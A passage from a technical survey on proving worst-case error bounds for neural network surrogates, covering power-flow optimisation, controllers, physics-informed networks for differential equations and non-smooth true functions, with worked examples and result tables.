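A distance above 100% is possible because nothing keeps the network's answer within the generators' limits. In about half the cases, the largest distance was at the slack generator, which has to make up any difference between total demand and the other generators' predicted output. The low extra cost on the 118-bus grid is not very reassuring, because the same networks could exceed a generator's limits by 998 MW on a grid with a maximum total load of 4,242 MW.

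Including the optimality conditions made the problem much harder. Venzke and colleagues bounded the violations for grids of up to 300 buses in 1.4 minutes on average. Bounding the distance and extra cost took 25.6 minutes for 118 buses and did not finish within three hours for 162.

If a unit was always on or always off in the samples, they also fixed it in that state, which removed more than half of the on/off choices. This shortcut weakens the guarantee because an unsampled input could still switch one of those units. The results are exact only if no input in the domain does so.

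The worst inputs lay at the edge of the domain. On three of the grids, excluding the outer 8 percentage points at each end of every load's range reduced all the worst-case values by more than 80%. One can therefore train a network on a larger domain than the one in which it will be used.

If the only question is the extra cost, the optimality conditions are unnecessary. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Optimality Verification for Optimization Proxies*, let y be any answer within the limits and maximise

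c(x, N(x)) − c(x, y),

where c is the cost. The maximisation makes the cost of y as low as possible, so y ends up at the optimum without further conditions. This works even for non-convex problems, where the KKT conditions can also hold at answers that are not optimal. It doesn't work for distance, because maximising |y − N(x)| would select the permitted answer furthest from the network's.

Chen and colleagues used networks with a repair step that keeps generators within their limits and matches total supply to demand. On a 300-bus grid whose overall demand could vary by 5%, their formulation reduced the solving time from 4.9 hours to 2.9. On a 1,354-bus grid, the solver did not finish within six hours. When demand could vary by 20%, the largest extra cost they found was about $0.58 million, but the upper limit they proved was $236 million.

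### Why real power flow is harder

The state of an alternating-current (AC) grid is the complex voltage at every bus. The current through a line depends linearly on the voltages at its two ends, and power is voltage times current, so power depends on products of voltages. The AC power-flow equations require that, at every bus, generation minus demand equals the power flowing into the grid from that bus.

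These products make the problem non-convex. For example, in a simpler circuit, a load is connected to a source of voltage 1 through a line of resistance 1. If the voltage at the load is v, the current is 1 − v, so the load receives power v(1 − v). This power is 0.16 at v = 0.2 and at v = 0.8, but 0.25 halfway between them. A convex set contains every point between any two of its members, so the set of voltages that deliver 0.16 is not convex. Methods that rely on convexity can therefore stop at a local optimum and miss the global one.

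*Global Performance Guarantees for Neural Network Models of AC Power Flow* (Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis, 2022) verifies networks that predict power flows from voltages. The power flows are an explicit quadratic function of the voltages, but the networks have 27 to 399 inputs. Even with 27 inputs, halving each input's range once would produce 134 million boxes, so splitting the domain as in the previous section is infeasible.

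Their method, Sequential Targeted Tightening, uses a semidefinite relaxation like those described earlier, which replaces products with new variables. On its own, this relaxation can give an infinite error bound, because the variable that stands for x² must be at least x² but has no upper limit. The method adds upper limits by multiplying known inequalities together to get constraints called Sherali–Adams cuts.

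Two such cuts prove half of the error bound in the running example, where the true function is x² on [0, 1]. Let y be the output of ReLU(x − 0.5), so that N(x) = 0.5x + y. We know that x, 1 − x, y and y − x + 0.5 are all non-negative. Multiplying them in pairs gives

x(y − x + 0.5) ≥ 0 and (1 − x)y ≥ 0.

The two left sides sum to 0.5x + y − x², which is N(x) − x². The network therefore never falls below the true function, and the proof needs no splitting.

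A real grid has too many products to include them all. The 14-bus problem has 398 inequalities and so 158,404 products. The method solves the problem with a few cuts, adds the missing cuts that the solution violates most, and solves again. Each round gives a valid bound that is at least as tight as the one before. In one test, adding 32 cuts made about 2,500 others hold as well.

Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis compared their bounds with those that Gurobi, a leading commercial solver, reached in the same time. The table gives averages for the error in active power at the five most connected buses of each grid, with loads varying by up to 50%.

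| Buses | Inputs | ReLU units | Gurobi's bound divided by the new bound | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 27 | 25 | 38 | 16 s |
| 57 | 113 | 50 | 46 | 128 s |
| 118 | 235 | 75 | 7.7 | 319 s |
| 200 | 399 | 100 | 3,041 | 2,007 s |

The ratios compare two upper bounds, so they don't show how close either is to the true error. In one 57-bus problem where Gurobi found the exact answer, the new bound came within 5% of it. Gurobi was almost a hundred times faster on that problem because the quadratic part happened to be convex.

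Each run bounds one output in one direction. At 2,007 seconds per run, checking all 1,090 outputs of the 200-bus network in both directions would take about 50 days on one machine. The networks were also small, and Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis expected much larger semidefinite problems to be impractical to solve.

### Larger grids, different guarantees

More recent work has reached larger grids by bounding constraint violations. Giraud and colleagues compared two designs for AC optimal power flow. In one, the network predicts the generator settings and a conventional solver computes the voltages. Bound propagation cannot pass through that solver, because the solver iterates until it converges and has no fixed formula. A verifier could instead include the power-flow equations as constraints, but Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis cite an earlier attempt on a 39-bus grid that failed to find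 the worst line-flow violation within five hours.

The other design predicts every voltage directly, so explicit formulas give all the currents and powers. α,β-CROWN can then check whether any violation exceeds a given threshold, and a binary search finds the smallest threshold that it can prove is never exceeded. Giraud and colleagues also included fast CROWN bounds on the violations in the training loss. The table shows the largest violations of the voltage limits, in units where a normal voltage is about 1.

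| Buses | Ordinary training: test data | Ordinary training: certified | Training with bounds: test data | Training with bounds: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 0.00 | 3.44 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| 118 | 0.03 | 1.32 | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| 300 | 0.13 | 2.73 | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| 793 | 0.01 | 53.0 | 0.05 | 0.35 |

Training with bounds seems mainly to make the networks easier to verify. On the 793-bus grid, the certified violation fell from 53.0 to 0.35, while the largest violation in the test data rose from 0.01 to 0.05. Giraud and colleagues acknowledge that a violation of 0.35 would still be far too large in practice. On the 57-bus grid, they proved that the network trained with bounds never overloads a line.

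A neural network's solution may respect every limit and still not supply the power that customers need, because the predicted voltages can imply the wrong loads. On the 793-bus grid, the average accuracy for individual active loads fell from 89.5% to 84.9% when training included the bounds.

A tight error bound on the voltages may not help. *Physics-Informed but Not Physics-Consistent* (2026) found in four kinds of network that small voltage errors can cause large violations of the power balance. Giraud and colleagues give the example of a line with so little reactance that a voltage error of 0.01 becomes a current error of about 50. The tolerance therefore has to apply to the quantity that matters to the user.

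*Maximal Load Shedding Verification for Neural Network Models of AC Line Switching* (Chevalier, Starkenburg and colleagues, 2025) studies networks that decide which power lines to switch off to reduce wildfire risk. It searches for inputs that force the operator to cut off the most customers, even after adjusting the generators as well as possible. The networks have up to about 10 million parameters.

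The result is a guaranteed lower bound on the worst case, so it can prove that a network is dangerous but not that it is safe. The relaxed power-flow equations give the operator more options than the real grid does, so the calculation never overestimates the loss for a given input. The search over inputs is local and may miss worse ones.

### Exact comparison with a linear controller

A model predictive controller plans the best sequence of actions at every time step and carries out the first. If the system and the limits are linear and the cost is quadratic, that first action is a piecewise linear function of the state. For a given set of active limits, the KKT conditions are linear equations, and their solution is a linear function of the state plus a constant. This function changes where a limit becomes active or inactive, as min(2x, 1) does at x = 0.5 in the small example.

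A ReLU network is also piecewise linear, so a mixed-integer program can compute the worst-case error exactly. *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening* (2024) writes this as a single maximisation, using the KKT conditions to represent the controller and binary variables to represent the network. This avoids listing the pieces of the controller's function, whose number can grow exponentially with the number of constraints, but solving the program can still take exponential time.

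The error bound can then prove that the network controls the system safely. *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2022) starts from a controller that keeps the system stable even if its actions are wrong by up to a known amount. If the network's worst-case error is no larger than that amount, the network also keeps the system stable, provided that a simple linear controller takes over near the target. A larger error does not prove instability because, as *Reliably-stabilizing piecewise-affine neural network controllers* (2021) points out, the error would also have to occur at a particularly harmful state.

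### Certifying a nonlinear controller by its training data

For a nonlinear system, the controller's function is generally not piecewise linear. Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026), in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, return to the covering argument with Lipschitz constants but choose the tolerance first. They design a controller that tolerates action errors up to ε, then calculate how densely to sample it to guarantee that the network's error stays within ε.

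Let ε_D be the largest error allowed on the training data, and let L_C and L_N be Lipschitz constants of the controller and the network. Every state must then lie within a distance

δ = (ε − ε_D)/(L_C + L_N)

of a training point. During training, the method rescales the network's weights to keep L_N below its limit. If the trained network exceeds ε_D on any training point, one has to train again.

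Their main example is a chemical reactor with four concentrations as inputs and one feed concentration as the action. The tolerance was 0.05, a tenth of the action's range. With ε_D = 0.01, L_C = 3.1531 and L_N = 3.5, the formula gives δ = 0.006, which required 6,417,883 training points. The controller took 20.7 milliseconds on average to solve for each action, so computing the points one after another would take about 37 hours. The finished network, with three hidden layers of 32 units, took 0.59 milliseconds per action, about 35 times faster than the controller.

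The largest error on the training data was 0.0014, well below the permitted 0.01. Using this value in the covering argument gives a bound of 0.041. Over 16,000 steps of simulation, the largest error was 0.0009. Most of the difference between the bound and this error is the 0.04 of slack from adding the two Lipschitz constants.

The theorem also needs the controller's answer to change smoothly near each state, so it assumes that the active limits are independent of one another, that each has a positive multiplier, and that the objective curves upwards in every direction the active limits allow. The multiplier condition usually fails at states where a limit is just becoming active. These states normally form surfaces, and under continuous random disturbances the probability of landing exactly on such a surface is zero. The safety guarantee therefore holds with probability one, but not for every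 possible trajectory.

Dense sampling is not quite sufficient either, because the nearby training point must also belong to the same smooth region as the state in question. The spacing δ doesn't ensure this, and Alsmeier and colleagues state it as a separate condition.

The weakest part of the reactor certificate is the value of L_C, which may be too low because it is estimated from slopes at 10,000 points. The measured training error is smaller than required, so the bound of 0.05 would still hold if the true constant were as high as 4.58, which is 45% above the estimate. But nothing in the example proves that the constant is below 4.58.

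### Global optimisation of chemical-process surrogates

Chemical engineers often have the original model as a set of equations, which a global solver can compare with the surrogate. *Guaranteed Accuracy of Machine Learning-Based Surrogate Models Using Bilevel Optimization* (Doncevic, Mitsos and colleagues, 2021) uses the solver MAiNGO to do this. A deterministic global solver uses branch and bound, so it tracks both the largest error found and a proved upper limit on the error. When these differ by no more than a small tolerance, the largest error found is, to within that tolerance, the surrogate's maximum error relative to the original model anywhere in the domain.

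Doncevic and colleagues alternate this search with training on the inputs where the error is largest. Bemporad's loop is similar, but its search does not give a proven upper limit on the error. When the surrogate's training problem is convex, the Doncevic loop is guaranteed to find the smallest possible worst-case error. Training a neural network is not convex, so the solver can certify the network's error but cannot rule out a better network of the same size.

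The domain can also be smaller than a full box of inputs. Haddad and colleagues include the design problem's constraints in the verification, because an optimiser will never choose a design that violates them. This tightens the error estimates, as they demonstrated on a simple reactor.

Globally optimising a surrogate does not bound its error. *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026) finds the settings of a gas reformer for which a network predicts the most hydrogen. The solver proves that no other settings have a higher prediction, but the prediction may be wrong.

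Suppose the surrogate's error is at most ε everywhere, and the solver finds the settings with the highest prediction. The true value at those settings is then within 2ε of the true maximum. It is at most ε below the highest prediction, and the true maximum is at most ε above the highest prediction, because no settings have a true value more than ε above their own prediction.

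## What if the true function is the solution of a differential equation?

A differential equation also defines the true function by a condition instead of a formula. The condition relates the solution's value at each point to its derivatives there, and therefore to its values nearby, so the unknown is a whole function u. A verifier can't treat the true answer at each input as a separate unknown number y, as it can for an optimisation problem. The values of u are known only where the problem specifies them, such as at the starting time.

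Physics-informed neural networks (PINNs) learn from the equation and the given initial and boundary values, without any other values of u. The network usually takes a time and a position and returns an estimate v of u at that point. Training computes the derivatives of v at sampled points, substitutes them into the equation, and adjusts the weights to reduce the residual and the mismatch with the initial and boundary values. The finished network can be much faster than a conventional solver. *Efficient Error Certification for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Eiras, Bibi and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from groundwater contamination in which a solver takes about 60 seconds per point and a PINN takes 0.0027 seconds.

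A proof that v is close to u combines a bound on the residual with a stability estimate. The residual bound must hold over the whole domain, but it involves only v and the equation, which are both known. The stability estimate is a theorem of the form

error ≤ C · (residual + initial mismatch + boundary mismatch).

Without a known value of C, a small residual proves nothing about the size of the error.

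### Why a small residual can hide a large error

The function x² from the running example solves the equation u′ = 2x with u(0) = 0. The two-unit network N has slope 0.5 on the left half of [0, 1] and 1.5 on the right half, so its residual N′ − 2x falls from 0.5 to −0.5 on each half. The error at x is the integral of the residual from 0 to x. The residual is at most 0.5 in absolute value, so the error is at most 0.5. Integrating the absolute value of the residual gives a tighter bound of 0.25. The true worst-case error is 1/16, because the positive and negative parts of the residual cancel, which neither bound takes into account.

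In this equation, an error that arises at one point carries over unchanged to later points. Other equations amplify errors or damp them. Let u′ = au on [0, 1] with u(0) = 1, and suppose that a network has the right initial value and a residual of at most 0.001. The error is then at most

0.001 · (exp(a) − 1)/a.

The error bound is 0.0001 for a = −10 and 2.2 for a = 10. A constant residual of 0.001 reaches both bounds, so errors can differ by a factor of 22,000 for the same residual.

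Sometimes no constant C exists for which the error is at most C times the residual. For example, every multiple of sin(πx) solves u″ = −π²u with u(0) = u(1) = 0, so a network could have a residual of zero and be arbitrarily far from the solution its user wanted.

Kinks in the network cause a different problem. The second derivative of a ReLU network is zero everywhere except at its kinks, where it doesn't exist. If the equation is u″ = 0 with u = 0 at both ends, a tent-shaped function of any height has zero residual except at its kinks, even though the only solution is u = 0. PINNs for second-order equations therefore usually use smooth activation functions such as tanh.

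### A stability estimate for the heat equation

Haugen, Stepanenko and Hansen (2025), in *Trustworthy AI in numerics*, use the heat equation as their main example:

∂u/∂t = κΔu,

where κ is the diffusivity and Δ adds up the second derivatives in space. Each space coordinate runs from −1 to 1, the temperature on the boundary is zero, and the initial temperature is a given function g. They multiply the network's output by a factor such as 1 − x², which is zero on the boundary, so v has no boundary mismatch. The estimate is

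max over t of ‖u − v‖ ≤ (√d / (π√κ)) · ‖residual‖ + ‖v(·, 0) − g‖,

where d is the number of inputs, including time. The norm ‖·‖ is the square root of the integral of the square. The integral covers space for the temperature differences, and both space and time for the residual.

The proof uses the fact that the error itself obeys a heat equation in which the residual acts as a heat source. Let E be the norm of the error at a given time and R the norm of the residual at that time. In one space dimension, the rate of change of E² is at most

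2RE − (κπ²/2)E².

The first term limits how much the residual can add, and the second is the least that diffusion removes, given that the error is zero on the boundary. Whatever E is, this expression is at most 2R²/(κπ²). Integrating this bound over time and taking the square root gives the estimate for d = 2.

This norm is a kind of average, so, like the mean squared error, it doesn't rule out a tall, narrow spike. In a revised version of the paper, Haugen and colleagues also bound the slope of the error:

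‖slope of error‖ ≤ ‖slope of initial mismatch‖ + ‖residual‖/√κ.

On an interval of length 1, a function that is zero at both ends is never larger than half the norm of its slope, so in one space dimension a bound on the norm of the error's slope also bounds the worst-case error. In two or more space dimensions it doesn't, because a very narrow spike can be tall even if the norm of its slope is small.

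The constants for the heat equation don't depend on how long the simulation runs. Waves don't die out on their own, so errors in them persist, and the corresponding estimate for the wave equation multiplies the residual by √T/c, where T is the duration and c is the wave speed. A simulation 100 times as long therefore has a constant ten times as large.

### Bounding the residual at every point

Eiras and colleagues developed ∂-CROWN to bound a PINN's residual over its whole domain. It extends CROWN from the network's output to its derivatives.

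With one hidden layer and one input, the network is a sum of terms w·tanh(ax + b). Its first derivative is the sum of w·a·tanh′(ax + b), and its second is the sum of w·a²·tanh″(ax + b). On a small box, ∂-CROWN bounds the input of each unit, encloses tanh′ and tanh″ between lines over that range, and adds up the lines.

In a deeper network, the chain rule multiplies the derivative of each layer by the derivative of the layer before. Both factors vary over the box, so the method needs linear bounds on products. If p ≥ p₁ and q ≥ q₁, then (p − p₁)(q − q₁) ≥ 0, and therefore

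pq ≥ p₁q + q₁p − p₁q₁.

The right side is linear in p and q. This inequality and three similar ones form a McCormick envelope, which also handles products in the equation itself, such as u·∂u/∂x in Burgers' equation, a simplified model of fluid flow. If p and q each vary by w over the box, each bound is off by at most w²/4, so splitting the box tightens the envelope quickly.

∂-CROWN also samples the residual and always splits the box whose certified bound is furthest from the sampled extremes. This concentrates the splits where the residual is large or hard to bound. The table gives results for four published PINNs, each with two inputs, after two million splits per residual. Eiras and colleagues report squared values, and the table gives the square roots. The times are for a laptop.

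| Equation | Hidden layers | Certified initial error | Largest residual in 10⁶ samples | Certified residual | Time for residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers (fluid flow) | 8 × 20 units | 0.0016 | 0.134 | 0.321 | 3.2 days |
| Schrödinger (quantum mechanics) | 5 × 100 units | 0.0091 | 0.028 | 0.075 | 14 days |
| Allen–Cahn (alloys) | 6 × 40 units | 0.040 | 3.28 | 3.29 | 7.8 days |
| Diffusion–sorption (groundwater) | 7 × 40 units | 0 | 4.59 | 4.62 | 28 days |

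The certified residuals are within 1% of the sampled maximum for the last two equations and within a factor of three for the first two. Training the Burgers network took 13 minutes, but certifying its residual took about 350 times as long. Certifying the initial and boundary conditions was much faster, at most 40 minutes each, because they involve one input fewer and at most a first derivative.

Within a limit of 10,000 seconds, ∂-CROWN reached a bound of 3.6 on the Burgers residual. Interval arithmetic gave a much looser bound of 53, although it processed almost 40 times as many splits. LiRPA, an existing tool that propagates bounds backwards through the full computation, reached 13. Eiras and colleagues expect the bounds to loosen further for equations with higher derivatives, since each derivative in effect makes the network deeper.

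The residuals in the table do not rank the networks by accuracy, because multiplying an equation by 10 multiplies its residual by 10 but leaves its solutions unchanged. The Allen–Cahn network has a residual of more than 3 at some point, but its measured mean error was 0.008. For Burgers' equation, Eiras and colleagues compared networks from different stages of training against a numerical solver and found that larger residuals correlated with larger errors, but they state that their framework gives no formal guarantee on the error.

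### From residual to error for Burgers' equation

One can sometimes supply the missing stability estimate separately. For Burgers' equation, the argument used for the heat equation gives a constant that is valid but too large to be useful. The norm of the error can grow exponentially, at a rate of half the steepest downward slope of v, and solutions of Burgers' equation develop steep fronts. If that slope stayed at 100 for half a unit of time, the error could grow by a factor of exp(25), or about 72 billion.

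Measuring the error by its average absolute value removes this growth. A steep front can squeeze the error into a narrower region and make it taller, but it doesn't increase the total. If v has exactly the right boundary values, a classical argument for equations of this type gives

average |u − v| at time t ≤ average initial mismatch + average |residual| added up over time.

The problem Eiras and colleagues studied runs for one unit of time, so the certified values in the table would limit the average error to about 0.32. Their network misses the boundary values by up to 0.001, so a complete proof would need to correct for that.

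The error bound of 0.32 is weak, since the solution lies between −1 and 1 and the measured mean error was 0.0006. The bound is loose partly because the calculation replaces the average residual with the largest one. If the residual is large only near the front, its average could be far smaller. A certified integral of the residual would therefore give a tighter bound than a certified maximum.

### Certified integrals and the decision to accept a network

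Haugen and colleagues compute such integrals by dividing the domain into small cells, evaluating the integrand at the centre of each cell, and bounding how much it can change within the cell. In the running example, the residual N′ − 2x changes by at most w between the centre of a cell of width w and its edge. With eight cells, the integral of its absolute value provably lies between 0.125 and 0.375. Halving w halves the uncertainty.

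For the heat equation, the residual contains second derivatives of the network, so bounding how fast the residual changes requires third derivatives. The chain rule has 2 kinds of term for the second derivative, 5 for the third and 15 for the fourth. Haugen and colleagues avoid writing out the full formulas for a deep network by passing bounds from one layer to the next.

Their verification algorithm takes a network and a tolerance:

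1. Compute certified upper bounds on the norms of the residual and the initial mismatch.
2. Insert them into the stability estimate.
3. If the result is below the tolerance, accept the network.
4. Otherwise, halve the width of the cells and start again.

The algorithm is sound, but it may run forever on a network it should accept. Suppose κ = 1/π² and v differs from the true solution only by a ripple, 0.001·sin(100πx). Taking two derivatives multiplies the ripple by (100π)², so the residual is 10·sin(100πx). Over one unit of time, the stability estimate then gives a bound of about 14, although the error is only 0.001. A finer grid would not help, because the residual really is that large.

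Haugen and colleagues therefore also apply the algorithm to a sequence of networks, cycling through a growing number of them. If the sequence contains networks arbitrarily close to u in value and in first and second derivatives, the procedure is guaranteed to accept one eventually. The basic algorithm never formally rejects a network, but in practice one can also compute certified lower bounds on the norms and stop working on a network once they show that it can never pass.

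Haugen and colleagues give a theoretical reason for checking networks after training instead of looking for a training method with a guarantee. Even for some simple convex optimisation problems, no algorithm can reliably approximate an optimum with an error below a certain threshold if it receives only approximations of the problem's numbers, however precise. Randomised algorithms cannot do so with a probability above 1/2 either. The threshold can be anywhere between 0 and 1, depending on the class of problems. They argue that training neural networks has the same limitation. This rules out a general guarantee in advance, but a particular training run may still succeed, and the verification algorithm can then prove it.

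The example in the 2025 version is a network with two hidden layers of 100 units and the activation function max(0, z)³. The network approximates the solution of the heat equation in one space dimension with κ = 1/π² and initial temperature sin(πx). A computation on a grid of 3.2 billion cells, which took about ten hours on one graphics processor, established that the squared norm of the residual is (1.34 ± 0.06) × 10⁻⁵. The residual contributes only 0.0053 to the error bound.

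The network satisfies the heat equation almost perfectly but starts from the wrong temperature. The squared norm of the initial mismatch is about 1.025, so the full error bound is about 1.02. This bound is nearly tight, because the error at time zero equals the initial mismatch, which is at least 1.01. A surrogate that always predicted zero would have a smaller bound of exactly 1, because it would have no residual and the initial temperature has norm 1.

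The uncertainty in the residual norm also fell slowly. Making the cells a quarter as wide, which takes 16 times as many cells, reduced it by a factor of 4.6. The revised version approximates the residual by a linear function on each cell, so the uncertainty falls with the square of the cell width. The same refinement should then reduce it by a factor of about 16. This requires bounds on the network's fourth derivatives, which the revised version provides for tanh networks with any number of layers.

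Gründler, Maibaum and Petersen (2026), in *Certified and accurate computation of function space norms of deep neural networks*, concentrate the cells where they matter most. Their method, AdaQuad, uses interval arithmetic to enclose the network and its first and second derivatives on each box. This gives a lower and an upper bound on the integral. AdaQuad then selects boxes that together account for at least a share θ of the total uncertainty, and refines them until their uncertainty has fallen to a fraction ρ of what it was. The total falls to at most

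1 − θ(1 − ρ)

of its previous value. With θ = ρ = 1/2 this is 3/4, so 25 rounds reduce the uncertainty more than a thousandfold. The number of boxes grows from round to round, however, and the experiments cover only one and two inputs.

AdaQuad can often integrate a ReLU network's output exactly. If the same set of units is on at every corner of a box, that set is on throughout the box, because the region where exactly those units are on is convex. The network is then linear on the box, and a simple formula gives the integral.

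AdaQuad also bounds the residuals of PINNs, including one for an elliptic equation, which describes a steady state. Gründler and colleagues note that earlier work by Hillebrecht and Unger proved error bounds for PINNs but evaluated the residual norms only at discrete points. Certified integration can bound those norms over the whole domain, but the user still needs a stability estimate for the equation.

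### Enclosing the solution from above and below

Some equations allow a proof that needs no separate constant C. Let u′ = −u with u(0) = 1. If a function v starts at 1 or higher and satisfies v′ ≥ −v for t ≥ 0, it can never fall below u. The function 1 − t + t²/2 meets these conditions. The function 1 − t also starts at 1 but satisfies the reverse inequality, so it can never rise above u. So u(0.5) is between 0.5 and 0.625, and its true value is about 0.607. Gründler and colleagues cite work by Tanaka and Yatabe, who used interval arithmetic to check such inequalities for PINNs that solve ordinary differential equations.

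*Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to safety. Suppose a controller steers a system away from an unsafe set until time T while a disturbance pushes it towards that set. The backward reachable tube is the set of states from which the disturbance can drive the system into the unsafe set by time T despite the controller.

Let g(x) be a function that is zero or negative exactly on the unsafe set. The value function V*(t, x) is the lowest value that g reaches between times t and T if the system starts at x and both sides play as well as possible. The system can be forced into the unsafe set exactly when V* ≤ 0. The value function solves

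∂V/∂t + min(0, H) = 0, with V(T, x) = g(x),

where H is the rate at which the motion changes V when the controller tries to raise it and the disturbance tries to lower it. V* often has kinks, so it solves the equation in a generalised sense.

If a network V differs from g by at most ε₁ at time T and its residual is at most ε₂ everywhere, then

|V(t, x) − V*(t, x)| ≤ ε₁ + ε₂(T − t).

To prove this, Solanki and colleagues treat the residual as a change to the game's payoff. They define two modified games, one that adds ε₂ to the payoff for each unit of time the game continues and one that subtracts it. The network's values lie between the values of these two games, apart from the mismatch ε₁. The changes to the payoff total at most ε₂(T − t), so each modified game's value is within that amount of the original's.

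If ε is the whole bound, every state with V ≤ −ε is in the true tube, and every state with V > ε is outside it. Treating all states with V ≤ ε as dangerous is therefore safe. One condition is that the system stays in the region where the residual bound holds. A trajectory that starts near the edge of this region might leave it before time T, and the bound then does not apply to that starting state.

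Solanki and colleagues check the residual with dReal and retrain on any counterexample, as Abate and colleagues do. Their test system is a double integrator, an object whose acceleration is the control input. The network learns which positions and velocities the object can reach within one unit of time from an initial disc. It has one hidden layer of 16 units with sine activations and also receives the squares of its inputs. The table shows each attempt to certify a smaller bound.

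| ε | Training before the check | Time for dReal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 837 s | 1,367 s | certified |
| 0.27 | none | 22 s | counterexample |
| 0.27 | 181 s | 2,735 s | certified |
| 0.243 | none | 5,537 s | certified |
| 0.2187 | none | 237 s | counterexample |

Further training couldn't bring even the sampled error below 0.2187, so 0.243 was the best certified error bound. The function x₁² + x₂² − 0.5 describes the initial disc, and adding 0.243 to the 0.5 makes the disc's radius 22% larger. The certificate is therefore fairly coarse, even though the network is very small and the system has only two state variables. Solanki and colleagues acknowledge that dReal limits the size of the network.

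The formula ε₁ + ε₂(T − t) doesn't depend on how one obtains ε₂, so a faster verifier could replace dReal.

### Networks in computer-assisted proofs

Mathematicians also use approximate solutions to prove that an exact solution exists. In the applications so far, the approximation may be the only evidence of what the solution looks like. One standard method resembles the proof that x² = 2 has a solution near 1.4. At 1.4, the residual x² − 2 is −0.04, the slope is 2.8, and the slope changes by 2 per unit of x. Let δ be the size of the residual, C one divided by the slope, and K the rate at which the slope changes. If

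2C²Kδ ≤ 1,

an exact solution exists within 2Cδ of the approximation. Here the left side is 0.02, and the theorem places a solution within 0.029 of 1.4. The true distance is 0.014.

For a differential equation, C bounds how strongly the solution of the linearised equation responds to a small disturbance. It plays the same role as the constant in a stability estimate, and finding it is often the hardest part of the proof. The residual must be small enough for the condition to hold, so the approximation must be accurate, but it can come from any source.

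Networks have begun to supply such approximations. Haugen and colleagues describe a 2026 paper by Ganeshram and others that used PINNs to compute a candidate for a self-similar blow-up in the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. In such a blow-up, the flow keeps its shape while it shrinks and intensifies without limit in a finite time. Ganeshram and colleagues approximated the trained network with splines and applied interval arithmetic to the splines, rather than bounding the network's derivatives directly. Any resulting proof depends on the certified bounds for the splines and on the stability analysis, and the network only finds the candidate.

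Haugen and colleagues distinguish this use of networks from OpenAI's 2026 resolution of the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, in which language models constructed the proof.

Splines are convenient because they consist of polynomials, whose derivatives and integrals are easy to enclose. Gründler and colleagues note that existing computer-assisted proofs use finite-element approximations for the same reason, and that the methods these proofs use to compute norms don't carry over to neural networks. Haugen and colleagues suggest that their derivative bounds could make it simpler to certify the Euler candidate, since the bounds apply directly to the network.

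## What happens to the bounds where the function is not smooth?

The Taylor enclosures need a second derivative, and the covering argument needs a Lipschitz constant. Many real systems lack one or both at some inputs. A valve that opens at a set pressure puts a kink in the true function, and a planner that switches from one route to another puts a jump in it.

Verifiers can bound a network's output despite its kinks, because they handle ReLUs exactly or enclose them between lines. Non-smoothness causes difficulties when it is in the true function or when a proof uses the network's derivatives.

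### Kinks in the true function

Suppose f(x) = |x| on the box [−h, h], and we want to enclose it between two lines. The lower line can't be above 0 at x = 0. The upper line must be at least h at both ends, so it is at least h at x = 0 too. The lines are therefore at least h apart there, whatever their slopes.

If a smooth function's second derivative is at most M in absolute value, the function fits between two parallel lines Mh²/2 apart. The tangent at the centre guarantees this gap if the function curves in only one direction, and twice this gap otherwise. Halving the box therefore divides the gap by four for a smooth function, but only by two at a kink.

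In several dimensions, the kink is a surface, and every box that crosses it has to be small. Assume for simplicity that the same formulas hold for cubes with sides of length 2h, that M = 2, and that the enclosure must be no wider than 0.01. A smooth function on the unit cube then needs h = 0.1, which gives 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 cubes. Cubes that cross a kink need h = 0.01, and a flat kink surface through the whole domain crosses about 50 × 50 = 2,500 of them, or a few times as many if it is slanted.

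The number of inputs, d, determines whether most of the cubes are needed for the kink. For a width w, the smooth part needs a number of cubes proportional to w^(−d/2), and the kink needs a number proportional to w^(−(d−1)). In one dimension, the kink adds only a few small cubes. In two dimensions, both counts grow at the same rate as w shrinks, and from three dimensions on, the count for the kink grows faster. Reducing the width in the example to 0.001 takes about 4,100 cubes for the smooth function and 250,000 for the kink.

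If the kink surface is perpendicular to one of the axes, the boxes need to be thin only along that axis, and a single slab 0.02 thick can cover the whole surface. A method that chooses which axis to split can take advantage of this. For a slanted or curved surface, no choice of axis helps.

Splitting at the kink removes the extra computation if the kink's location is known. For example, |x| is a straight line on each side of zero, so one split there makes the enclosure exact. If the kink comes from an absolute value, minimum or maximum, one can instead rewrite that operation with ReLUs. For example, |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and the controller min(2x, 1) from an earlier example equals 1 − ReLU(1 − 2x). The verifier then treats these ReLUs as extra units of the network and handles their kinks exactly.

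This isn't practical when the true function is a large ReLU network, which has far too many kinks. In a box that contains kinks, the width of CROWN's enclosure generally shrinks only in proportion to h. That is probably one reason the compression test took 3.5 million boxes.

Kinks can also come from the geometry of a problem. Scarabosio (2021), in *Deep neural network surrogates for non-smooth quantities of interest*, trained surrogates to predict a physical field at fixed measuring points near an object of uncertain shape. The field has a kink at the object's boundary, so its value at a measuring point, as a function of the shape parameters, has a kink at every shape whose boundary passes through that point. For each measuring point, these shapes form a flat surface in the space of shape parameters.

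In the steady-state problem, with 8 to 64 shape parameters and up to 64 measuring points, the relative test error averaged over 2,048 samples stayed below 1%. A certificate would be much harder to get, even with only eight parameters. With the constants from the cube example, it would need 5⁸ (about 390,000) boxes for the smooth part and 50⁷ (about 780 billion) for the kink. The geometry determines where the kink is, so one could split the domain there, but one would still need numerical bounds on how much the field's value curves on each side.

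### Infinite slopes

The slope of √x grows without limit as x approaches 0, so √x has no Lipschitz constant on [0, 1] and the covering argument gives no bound. But √x never decreases, so on [0, h] it lies between 0 and √h. If h = 0.0001, that range is 0.01 wide.

On the box [0, h], Taylor's theorem gives an infinite remainder for √x because the second derivative is unbounded. The concavity rule of Mathiesen and colleagues gives a finite bound because it compares the function with its tangent only at the two ends of the box, where both are finite. The tangent at the centre, c = h/2, is √c/2 above the function at x = 0 and closer to it everywhere else. The enclosure therefore has a width of √c/2, or about 0.35√h, so a width of 0.01 requires h = 0.0008.

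| True function | Box | Width of the enclosure | h for a width of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
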